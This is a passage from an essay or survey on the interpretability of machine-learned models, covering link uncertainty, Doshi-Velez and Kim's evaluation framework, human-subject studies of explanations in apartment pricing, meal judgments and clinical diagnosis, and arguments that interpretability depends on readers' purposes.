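Michael Tamir and Elay Shech agree that some details are irrelevant, like the colour of the ink on a subway map, but they argue that others are different in kind, such as which stations the map connects. Sullivan (2022) replies in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* that relevance always depends on what people want to understand. A map has to show the right connections to represent the subway, but it can do so with a drawing or mathematical notation. She adds that people must at least know the general goal of an algorithm.

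Tamir and Shech also distinguish two kinds of link uncertainty, one in which a model lacks an empirical connection to its subject and one in which its data represent the wrong thing. Sullivan largely welcomes this distinction and treats a pneumonia model that predicted low risk for asthma patients as an example of the second.

Tamir and Shech disagree more with Sullivan about what a machine-learned model can be expected to explain. They suggest that such models help people understand relationships between features in the data, and should not be expected to explain causes. Sullivan answers that scientists use those relationships to understand the world. On Sullivan's account, scientists can get a possible cause from the model, but other research has to justify it. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears, because both sides deny that the model alone establishes the cause.

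A stronger objection concerns new cases. Gambhir and colleagues note that a network may predict well because its built-in tendencies, such as a preference for smooth curves, happen to suit the data. If nobody knows those tendencies, nobody can tell whether the network will still predict well when the data change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further, saying that scientific explanation appears untenable without knowing the reasons for a model's predictions. The melanoma network illustrates the problem, since its developers trained it mainly on white skin and it is unreliable on other skin tones. Testing could expose this without anyone reading the network, but only if someone thought to include those skin tones.

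Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan has misidentified what people don't know about machine-learned models. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, treats them as highly idealised toy models, like Schelling's. Jensen compares them instead to phenomenological models, which describe observed regularities without giving their causes. Jensen argues that such models already have an empirical basis, but that people don't know the causal mechanism behind the dependencies the models have found. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty.

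This better describes the network that predicts 78 conditions. Schelling started with a mechanism and didn't know whether it operated in real cities, whereas the network's developers started with real patients and didn't know what produced the correlations. But mechanism uncertainty doesn't fully replace link uncertainty. People can ask whether the melanoma network's correlations hold for darker skin without knowing how melanoma develops, and that question is about the link between model and world.

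Sullivan has also qualified her original position. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that the more harm a mistaken conclusion could cause, the more evidence we need from outside the model and the more transparency we need about the inferences it makes. On this view, opacity acceptable in a program that sorts photographs of galaxies could be unacceptable in one that recommends surgery.

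### Theory about networks and theory about the subject

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of theory that people who study a scientific model may need. Model theory concerns how neural networks represent information and generalise, while domain theory concerns the subject, such as the biology of proteins for a network trained on proteins. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpreting any network requires model theory, but that interpreting the protein network should require only minimal knowledge of proteins. They hope that biologists will instead learn about proteins from the network.

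This can be reconciled with the physicists' claim that explainability requires domain knowledge, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to know how the network computes its answers, while the physicists want to connect those answers with science. Someone could work out every step of the protein network's calculation and still not know whether real proteins behave that way. Wetzel and colleagues likewise warn that interpreting an algorithm doesn't necessarily lead to understanding the phenomenon it models.

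Even the study of the network may take more biology than Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest. They adopt three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, such as being a site where another molecule binds:

- The activations carry information about the property.
- The network uses that information in its task.
- Researchers can insert the activations where they don't belong and make the network more likely to treat another part of the protein as a binding site.

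To test the first condition, researchers have to know where some of the binding sites are. They can find a pattern of activations and measure its effects without this knowledge, but they need it to recognise what the pattern represents.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a successful network's representations correspond to something in the world, because its accurate predictions on new data would otherwise be a miracle. This is a good reason to think that the network represents something real, but not that it represents what people think it does. The network that predicts 78 conditions could succeed partly because it detects when doctors order tests, and still be a poor guide to the causes of disease.

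### From readability to truth and back

These cases show which conclusions people can draw about one property from another.

| Inference | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People can read the model, so its pattern is true. | No | Newton's law is just as readable with the wrong value of G. |
| Nobody can read the model, so its pattern is false. | No | The pendulum network is accurate for the lengths tested. |
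| The model's outputs agree with theory, so people can read it. | No | Physicists can check the pendulum network without understanding its weights. |
| The outputs agree with theory, so the model calculates them as the theory does. | No | A stored list of swing times would give the same answers. |
| People have checked the model's pattern against theory, so they know something about its behaviour. | Yes | They need a stated pattern to make the comparison. |

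If a model is readable and people read it correctly, the pattern they check is the one the model uses, so any error they find is in the model or its data, not in a separate explanation of it.

How strongly agreement with theory supports a model depends partly on how developers built it. *Machine learning and theory ladenness* (2026) argues that developers build machine-learned models mostly without regard to the theory of the field that uses them. If so, agreement with that theory can be informative, because developers didn't build it in. The physics-informed models that Gambhir and colleagues describe are an exception. Some classifiers, for example, are designed to give the same answer however a picture of a galaxy is rotated, so they would pass a rotation test even if they had learned nothing about galaxies.

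## Doshi-Velez and Kim: judging interpretability by what people can do

People can read a model correctly, check its pattern against theory and still make no better decisions with it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing claims about interpretability with experiments. The most direct experiment measures how well people do a real job using a model and its explanations.

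Doshi-Velez and Kim use a dictionary definition of interpretability, "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". This covers explanations made after training as well as models that people can read directly. It doesn't require anyone to check the patterns a model learns against domain knowledge.

Doshi-Velez and Kim found that researchers usually supported claims of interpretability in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared a type of model, such as rule lists, interpretable and then wrote algorithms to find better models of that type. Both relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim did not dismiss this, because researchers are human and their sense of what people can understand is some evidence. But that sense isn't enough to determine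 whether two rule lists are equally interpretable, or whether a model that uses few features is easier to understand than one that compares each patient with a few typical cases.

### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Some systems don't need to be interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim give as examples software that sorts mail by postcode, chooses advertisements or helps aircraft avoid collisions. They think an explanation is unnecessary if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if engineers have studied and tested the system so thoroughly that people trust it despite its imperfections.

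In their view, people need explanations when the problem is incomplete, meaning that developers have not fully written some goal into the problem the model learns to solve. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers may be uncertain about a missile's location, but they can still calculate how far off their estimate is likely to be.

Suppose 30 of 100 smokers in the flu clinic's records needed hospital care. The clinic can estimate the risk at 30%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and 10,000 similar records would reduce the margin to about 0.9. Now suppose the clinic also wants its score to be fair to patients, but nobody has defined fairness. The clinic can't calculate a margin of error for this problem, and more records won't solve it.

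Developers often can't specify safety completely because they can't list every situation in which a system might fail. If a self-driving car's surroundings varied in only 30 yes-or-no ways, such as whether it is raining, there would be more than a billion combinations to test. Scientific understanding is also hard to specify, because scientists have no formula for knowledge that a computer could maximize. They ask instead for explanations they can turn into knowledge.

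A lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to program, or the lender may fail to anticipate a bias. For example, researchers noticed only afterwards that some word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model, contained gender bias. A hospital's system might also pursue the wrong goal by choosing drugs that lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking them. Even when two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, are defined exactly, someone must still decide how much of one to give up for the other.

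This resembles Lipton's mismatch between training objectives and what people want, but Doshi-Velez and Kim also include missing inputs and constraints, and a poor understanding of the training algorithm. Like Lipton, they imply that better definitions would reduce the need for interpretability. They note that researchers on privacy and fairness made progress by formalizing those goals. Fairness can also illustrate why interpretability is still needed, because a formal rule can protect the groups that developers thought of but not the ones they overlooked.

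The argument shows when something is missing, but not that an explanation will reveal it. Anyone can read the flu score's weight for vaccination, but a doctor has to suggest that information about immune deficiency is missing. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to make the effects of such gaps visible. More testing or a better objective may sometimes work as well.

### Three kinds of evaluation

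Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

| Evaluation | Who takes part | What researchers measure | What success can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users | Performance on the real task, or part of it | The method helps these users with this task |
| Human-grounded | Usually members of the public | Performance on a simplified task | People can use this kind of explanation |
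| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formal stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules | The method does better by that measure |

In an application-grounded evaluation, doctors might diagnose patients with and without a model's explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to compare the model's explanations with ones written by people. If a colleague's note helps doctors far more than the model's explanation does, the explanation method could still be much better.

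Human-grounded evaluations cost less because they don't require specialists. They include forward and counterfactual simulation, as well as asking people which of two explanations is better. In a related test for topic models, which sort documents by subject, people try to spot an item that researchers have inserted into the model's output. The difficulty is simplifying the original task without removing what made it hard.

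Functionally grounded evaluations depend on earlier experiments with people. If an algorithm halves the number of leaves in a decision tree without losing accuracy, we can conclude that people will understand the tree better only if experiments have already shown that people do better with smaller trees. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this kind of evaluation mainly for types of model that researchers have already tested on people, for methods at an early stage, and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

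Doshi-Velez and Kim's main rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. A researcher who claims that a method helps doctors should test it with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task, while one who claims only that it finds shorter rule lists can count the rules.

The rule is harder to follow than to cite. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026) introduces a method for explaining the decisions of automatic controllers, such as those in greenhouses. It cites the 2017 paper for its expert evaluation, in which four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists rated explanations from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 3.43 for clarity and 3.08 for usefulness. These ratings measure seven people's opinions of the explanations, not whether the explanations would help an engineer run a greenhouse better. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*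 (2026), 166 people stood in for online shoppers and compared two styles of explanation for fake product reviews. This human-grounded study can establish which style people rate more highly, but it would take another experiment to find out whether shoppers catch more fake reviews.

Many researchers don't involve users at all. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 mentioned some form of testing with people in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of these, or 0.7% of the total, reported a human study. The true share is probably higher, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a common name for such work. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from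 leading conferences, which found that one in five involved real users. Many of the 128 human studies were also weak, asking little more than whether participants found the method explainable.

### A table of tasks and methods

Running a full trial for every new method would be slow, so Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to predict which methods would suit which tasks. They imagined a table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell would show how well people did that task with that method. One cell might record how much a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30.

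Researchers could then look for a few hidden factors that explain the whole table, much as a film website predicts a customer's ratings from other customers' ratings. The figures here are invented and show the improvement in people's accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Short tree | Additive model | Similar past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside decisions | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Gene research | 2 | 10 | 4 |
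| Screening social media posts | 9 | 7 | ? |

In the two complete columns, the row for screening posts equals the row for bedside decisions plus half the row for gene research. If the same relationship holds in the last column, similar past cases should improve screening by 6 + 2 = 8 points. The two factors might be the needs for speed and detail, but researchers can't tell from the calculation alone. They would have to guess what the factors stand for and test the guess, just as physicists had to work out what a network's latent variables meant.

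As a starting point, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that tasks might differ in whether people want to understand a whole model or one decision, which part of the problem is incompletely specified and how severely, how much time the user has, and how expert the user is. They expected that experts might prefer a somewhat larger model over a smaller, more opaque one if the larger model confirmed facts they knew.

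Doshi-Velez and Kim described explanations in terms of cognitive chunks, the basic units a person has to deal with. A chunk might be a single feature, a group of diseases that a doctor thinks of as "neurological disorder", or a typical case. The form and number of chunks could matter, and the two could interact, because one typical case contains far more information than one feature. Other possible factors were whether an explanation builds new chunks from old ones, whether the chunks combine in simple ways (for example, more of one never lowers the output), and how well people understand any probabilities in the explanation.

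Lage and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, tested some of these ideas in their experiments with imaginary aliens, but the new concepts that slowed readers down were artificial. In an example from an earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an alien that was "checking the news" or "coughing" counted as "windy". The experiments therefore measured the effort of learning an arbitrary chunk, an effort that a neurologist who has used the term "neurological disorder" for years no longer has to make.

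Filling the full table would be very expensive, because twenty tasks and twenty methods would require 400 trials, many with specialists. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged this and proposed shared collections of real problems, linked to experts who had agreed to test methods on them. They hoped cheaper experiments could identify the important factors first. That plan works only if results from formal measures and simplified tasks also hold for real tasks.

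### Formal rules and human checkers

Engineers sometimes describe what a robot may do in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. In one version, signal temporal logic, the formula G[470,491](z < 1.69) means that z stays below 1.69 between times 470 and 491. Many researchers have called such rules interpretable because every symbol has an exact meaning. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on people other than the papers' authors.

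They then ran their own test with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a grid-based game of capture the flag and a set of rules for the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could obey the rules or some plans that obeyed them could lose. Each person judged 30 cases and earned more money for correct answers.

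On average, participants got 45% of the answers right. Half the rule sets were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have averaged 50%. Participants usually recognized the valid sets, but they also usually approved rules that allowed the blue team to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety check. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

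The rule sets had between 17 and 49 symbols and between two and four levels of nesting, but neither measure of complexity significantly affected accuracy. The format (raw formula, English translation or decision tree) also had no significant effect, although participants tended to prefer the English. An algorithm that shortened these formulas would have scored well on a functionally grounded evaluation without clearly helping anyone. But the formulas were all fairly short, and Siu and colleagues think stronger influences may have hidden an effect of complexity.

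People who knew formal methods did better on average, but were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is a warning for researchers who rely on their own sense of what is interpretable. The test may have been unfair to the formal methods specialists, who don't necessarily practise checking rules by hand. Siu and colleagues avoid drawing conclusions about operators of real robots, who would have more training and more at stake.

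### The apartment-price experiments

Predicting what a model will do is one of the most common simplified tasks, so it matters whether people who do it well also make better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested both abilities in the same people. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants from an online marketplace for small jobs, and recorded their main hypotheses before collecting data.

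In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in one part of New York. Everyone saw eight features of each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. Four groups also had the help of a linear model, which used either two or all eight features and had its weights either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference between the four groups had to come from how the model was presented.

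After practising, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment, then saw the model's prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The table shows average results for ten ordinary apartments.

| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and the model's | Error in estimating the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
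| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected the people who saw the two weights, and who best predicted the model's estimates, to follow the model more closely. But they did not differ significantly in this from people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate on average than the people using it. Having a model reduced people's errors by at least $83,000, but seeing its weights did not reduce them further.

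The last two apartments tested whether people could spot a mistake. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms alone, so its price for the invented apartment was far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. For the real apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the model, but people who saw the weights made larger errors in estimating the price. People with no model did better on that apartment than those who had one.

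A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, produced much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned that they would have a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

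Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $950,000 has moved three-quarters of the way and scores 0.75. Scores did not differ significantly between people who saw the simplest model with its weights and people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Telling people that the predictions came from a human expert made no significant difference either. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

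Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd apartments, and that making an estimate beforehand had forced them to look at each one properly. They tested this on another 800 people, using only the two-feature model. Some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when there was one.

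The researchers call the problem information overload, but two weights are not much information. Distraction may be a better description, since participants could have been thinking about the formula instead of the apartment. The fourth experiment did not ask anyone to guess the model's prediction, so the effect doesn't depend on people sticking to an earlier guess.

These results concern one linear model and members of the public, and estate agents might have noticed the extra bathrooms without help. The visible weights hindered people who were pricing apartments but helped the researchers look for the model's flaws. The researchers designed the misleading apartments after reading how much the model added for a bathroom. This supports Doshi-Velez and Kim's plan to record results separately for each task, but it suggests that they would need to distinguish more tasks than they might have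 expected.

### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

In the apartment experiments, the same people predicted the model's output and estimated prices themselves. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave these two kinds of task to separate groups. Both groups saw 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognized.

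One group, with 183 people in the final analysis, predicted the AI's answers and was right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. Asked which AI they would prefer for judging meals, 62% chose the one that showed similar meals. A developer with only these results would conclude that the two kinds of explanation worked equally well and that users preferred the examples.

The other group, with 102 people, had to judge the meals themselves. The results reversed the preference and revealed a difference in performance.

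| People judging the meals | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Without the AI | 46% |
| With the AI's answer only | 68% |
| With the answer and an explanation | 74% |
| When the AI was wrong and showed similar meals | 63% |
| When the AI was wrong and listed ingredients | 48% |

Most people in this group preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients, although they were more likely to repeat its mistakes. So neither the prediction task nor people's preferences showed which explanation better protected people against errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

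They suggest that the difference comes from how much attention people pay to the explanations. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI's answer from it, but they can judge a meal while barely glancing at the explanation. In a small follow-up consistent with this account, 11 people thought aloud while judging meals, and 8 of them preferred the examples, as people in the prediction task had. Talking through their decisions may have made them look at the explanations more carefully. The same problem could affect many laboratory studies in which participants know that the explanations are what the researchers care about.

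### Trials with medical experts

Recent trials with clinicians come closer to the application-grounded evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The participants judged 65 images without help, then 65 with a model's estimate, and then 65 with an estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images from the model's training data, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like one they had seen at 30 weeks.

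Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. Their system gave written reasons and marked the relevant parts of the skin. In a third experiment, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with saliency maps.

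| Experts and measure | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clinicians, average error in fetal age | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| 35 neurosurgeons, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 76 dermatologists, balanced accuracy | not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that the dermatologists identified correctly. In the two trials that tested only experts, most of the improvement came from the AI's answer. Explanations added a statistically significant gain only for the dermatologists, roughly one more correct diagnosis in every 36 images.

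Even these gains may overstate the benefit of explanations. In all three trials, experts saw the explanations last, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The dermatologists also diagnosed the same images in both phases, and a second look may have helped them. But a trial with ten clinicians can easily miss a moderate benefit.

Individual results also varied widely around the averages. Among the dermatologists, 34 improved with explanations, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. One of Nicolson and colleagues' clinicians agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them generally did improve, unlike the people who judged meals. But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as a clinician's age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

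Agreeing with a model more often is an improvement only if the model is right. Nicolson and colleagues therefore measured appropriate reliance: relying on the model when its estimate is better than one's own and ignoring it when it is worse. Suppose a fetus is 200 days old, a clinician first estimates 220 days and the model estimates 205. It would be under-reliance for the clinician to ignore the model instead of moving towards its estimate. Clinicians relied on the model appropriately 65.8% of the time when they saw only its estimates and 69.2% when they also saw explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

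The fetal-age trial also shows how hard it is to set a realistic task. Clinicians normally work out a fetus's age from measurements, but here they had to judge it by eye, which they do not train to do. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so they would have done better by copying its estimates. Explanations might be more useful in a task where the expert knows things that the model does not.

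### Understanding and task success

The definition that Doshi-Velez and Kim adopted depends on the word "understandable", which they did not define. They admitted that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive and proposed to get working definitions from experiments. This is a reasonable way to begin, since people used thermometers long before they had a good theory of heat, although it helped that different thermometers mostly agreed.

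Measures of interpretability often disagree. People found the apartment model easiest to predict when it had two visible weights, yet those who could see the weights were worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues regard interpretability as a hidden property that researchers can't measure directly, so they vary how they present a model and observe several outcomes. If those outcomes move in opposite directions, one hidden property can't easily explain them all. Doshi-Velez and Kim's table allows for several hidden factors, and in that respect their programme fits Lipton's view better than their single definition does.

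The definition also doesn't require an explanation to be faithful. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias.

A further objection is that people may succeed at a task for reasons other than understanding. The clinicians' largest improvement came from seeing the model's estimate, which required no knowledge of how the model worked. An explanation can also make people spend longer on a case or persuade them to accept the model's answer. If the model is usually right, accepting its answers will raise their scores. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes this danger as the "white box paradox", in which a convincing explanation leads people to trust bad advice.

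Better controls can rule out some of these possibilities. Researchers can compare explanations with the model's bare answer, include enough cases where the model is wrong, and use placebos, which look like explanations but add no new information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared placebos with informative explanations in a task where participants chose the best age for people to start claiming US Social Security payments. If both had improved decisions equally, the content of the explanations could not have been the reason.

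How much this objection matters depends on the claim. A hospital that wants more accurate diagnoses can accept an improvement without knowing whether doctors understood the model, as long as the improvement also holds when the model makes mistakes. An auditor who must certify that a model does not discriminate needs to know what the model does, and a good score on ordinary cases is not enough.

Failure at a task can be misleading too, because people may understand a model but not use that understanding at the right moment. People who saw the apartment model's two weights had a good grasp of how it worked, but they still overlooked a tiny apartment with three bathrooms. A warning about the apartment fixed the problem without teaching them anything more about the model.

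Doshi-Velez and Kim say people need explanations because they can't write down everything they want from a model. This incompleteness also makes explanations hard to test, because researchers have to write down what counts as success before they can score a task. In practice, researchers plant a known mistake, such as the overpriced bathrooms, and count how many people catch it. The result is good evidence about mistakes of that kind, but much weaker evidence about ones nobody has imagined, like the missing heart rates that Caruana and colleagues came across while reading their pneumonia model. Evidence that reading a model helps people find such errors still comes mostly from individual discoveries, because no one can calculate what share of unknown errors people have found.

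## Whether interpretation belongs to the model or to its use

In the apartment-price studies, visible weights distracted people who were estimating prices but helped the researchers find the model's flaws. The weights were the same in both cases. The conclusion that interpretability therefore lies in how people use a model, not in the model itself, combines three claims that need separate arguments: that a model's readability depends on who reads it, that it depends on what the reader wants to do, and that interpretation is something people do with a model, not a property the model has.

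### A doctor, an auditor and a patient

Suppose the clinic adds a blood test to its flu score, again with an invented weight:

risk score = 2 × (age in decades) + 3 × (smoker) + 4 × (vaccinated) + 2 × (low albumin)

The clinic still phones everyone who scores 18 or more. One part of the formula is albumin, a blood protein that can be low because of poor nutrition or liver or kidney disease. A doctor knows what every part of the formula means, but a patient may never have heard of albumin and can only do the arithmetic. An auditor trained in statistics may know no more about albumin than the patient does, but will ask how the clinic scored people who never had the blood test. A sentence explaining albumin would let the patient understand that part without changing the formula, so readability depends partly on what the reader knows.

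The three people also want different things. The doctor has to decide whether to overrule the score for one patient, and needs to know what it leaves out, such as immune deficiency. The auditor wants to know whether the clinic neglects any group, and can see from the weights that, among non-smokers with normal albumin, vaccinated people get a call from the age of 70 and unvaccinated people only from 90. The patient, an unvaccinated non-smoker of 70 with normal albumin and a score of 14, wants to know why nobody phoned. The clinic would have phoned if this patient had been vaccinated. That answer is correct, but it gives the auditor very little information and could harm a patient who took it as medical advice.

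Knowledge and purpose can vary independently. A doctor who treats patients and also sits on an audit committee has the same knowledge in both roles but needs different information for each. Two patients with the same question may need different answers if one of them is a retired nurse.

Interpretation would be an activity even if there were only one reader with one purpose. The score contains a 4, but a person has to state that the score treats vaccination as a danger and check this against what doctors know about vaccines. The model can still make this work easier or harder, just as the way a book is written affects how easy it is to read.

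### Meeting the aim by other means

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan disputes the common view that opaque algorithms pose a "black box problem". Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can establish that a technical feature, such as a short list of rules, makes an algorithm interpretable. Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability to achieve other goals, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. Anyone who treats a lack of interpretability as the problem itself will overlook other ways to achieve those goals.

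Suppose, for example, that 100 people from each of two districts needed hospital care last winter, and the clinic had phoned 80 of them in one district and 50 in the other. The auditor can find this unequal service without looking at the model's weights, so the same comparison would work for a network with a billion parameters.

Justification is harder. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, explains Krishnan's point that the causes of an output are not reasons for it. Justifying an output by tracing its causal path through a network is like explaining why people gave an answer by describing "how their neurons are firing". Causes can still show that a justification is false. If the clinic says it phones the patients in most danger, the 4 points for vaccination are evidence that it doesn't.

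Krishnan's argument is mainly about why interpretability is valuable. Interpretability could still be a property of the model, just as sharpness is a property of a knife even though it is valuable only for cutting. Krishnan also doesn't go so far as to recommend giving up the concept.

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, use "intelligibility" for whatever people can know or infer about a system, and say it is "not a property of models (or model-classes) in isolation". They identify three kinds of intelligibility, each suited to a different set of goals.

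| Group | Goal | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| People the system affects | Get a different outcome | How a different input would have changed the output |
| Users | Apply the system well | What it is for and when it works |
| Engineers | Repair or adapt it | The internal process that produces the output |

The patient belongs to the first group and the doctor to the second. Zhou and Danks define the groups by goals, not job titles, because people with the same job can need different knowledge. An auditor who compares outputs needs only the first kind of knowledge, but one who has to recommend a repair needs the engineer's kind.

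A person can know what a program computes without knowing how it does so. Someone who knows that a program computes x² − y² can work out how any change in x or y affects the result, without knowing whether the program squares both numbers and subtracts or multiplies x − y by x + y. Both methods give 40 when x is 7 and y is 3. A person affected by the output doesn't need to know which method the program uses, so even a deep network can be intelligible to that person. A company can also explain what its program computes without revealing trade secrets.

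Zhou and Danks argue that intelligibility has value only when it helps people achieve their goals, and infer that it must come in several kinds. This inference is weak, since money also has value only for what people can do with it, yet it is the same thing for every buyer. Their examples support the conclusion better, because a patient's list of what-ifs and an engineer's account of the computation contain different information.

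Their view also implies that a false statement can make a system more intelligible. They accept this, though they mostly mean simplifications that leave out details a person will never need. They treat true information as the default, and they distinguish having good reasons to rely on a system from merely feeling that one understands it. But a useful falsehood is still not faithful to the model, so if "intelligible" covers both useful falsehoods and faithful explanations, people still need a separate word for faithfulness.

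Wortman Vaughan and Wallach's *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* likewise describes intelligibility as centred on people, with no solution that fits everyone.

### Opacity in medicine

Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands and use scanners they couldn't explain. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) asks why they should worry more about an opaque model. He answers that opacity matters when it interferes with a purpose, and that it threatens two purposes in clinical medicine: making sure a model works outside the data used to develop it, and helping clinicians make good decisions with it.

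Grote describes a study of models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many of them were accurate in testing but relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Finding out what a model uses can expose such shortcuts. Grote doesn't claim that transparency is necessary or sufficient for a model to work elsewhere, because larger and more varied datasets could in principle achieve the same result. In medicine, though, datasets are often small, privacy rules restrict sharing, and there are too many possible shortcuts to remove them all.

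The philosopher Alex John London proposes evaluating models as regulators evaluate drugs, preferably in randomised trials, without requiring anyone to know how the models work. Grote replies that a model's performance transfers to new settings less reliably than a drug's effect. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during development, but it couldn't grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor. This is a good reason not to rely on a trial at one hospital, but it supports repeating the trial elsewhere at least as much as it supports reading the model, because a readable model would also perform poorly on dark photographs.

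Grote disagrees with Zhou and Danks about what patients need. He thinks statistical summaries and images place too great a burden on patients, and would rather they learn in general terms how the model works from a clinician or a consent form. On this view, a patient's doctor must be able to read the model, but the patient need not.

Grote emphasises purposes but favours building interpretability into the model. These views are consistent, because the purpose can determine whether opacity is a problem even if the solution lies in the model's design. His main example is a network that compares lesions in breast X-rays with typical cases it has learned. Its designers used radiologists' markings to penalise it for relying on irrelevant parts of the image. Its AUC was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists. Grote notes that nobody knows whether the design reduced accuracy, because it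 isn't clear how well an unconstrained network would have performed.

He also asks whether it matters if engineers build a map of the important image regions into a network's last layers or add it afterwards. People who can't agree where a model ends may also disagree about what belongs to it.

### Choices and decisions

Gambhir and colleagues call interpretability and explainability "deliberate modeling choices rather than inherent properties". They want researchers to fix their plans in advance and to consider whether any decision depends on understanding the model before giving up flexibility to understand it. A physicist who needs a fast substitute for a known simulation may reasonably choose an opaque network. Gambhir and colleagues still set a minimum standard, because nobody doing science should accept an unknown model from a stranger.

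The contrast between a choice and a property is misleading because a property can be chosen, as when an owner chooses the colour of a house. Gambhir and colleagues themselves say that interpretability is mainly a feature of a model's form, and also that the user decides what counts as interpretable. These statements are consistent if researchers choose a form and that form then makes the model more or less readable to particular people.

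Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, apply a similar test to research. They argue that researchers should judge interpretability work by the decisions it makes possible, counting only actions that people would not otherwise have taken. They rate work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested, and they want researchers to say who should act. In one example, researchers traced a robot's performance to individual training demonstrations and removed the harmful ones. The robot then achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

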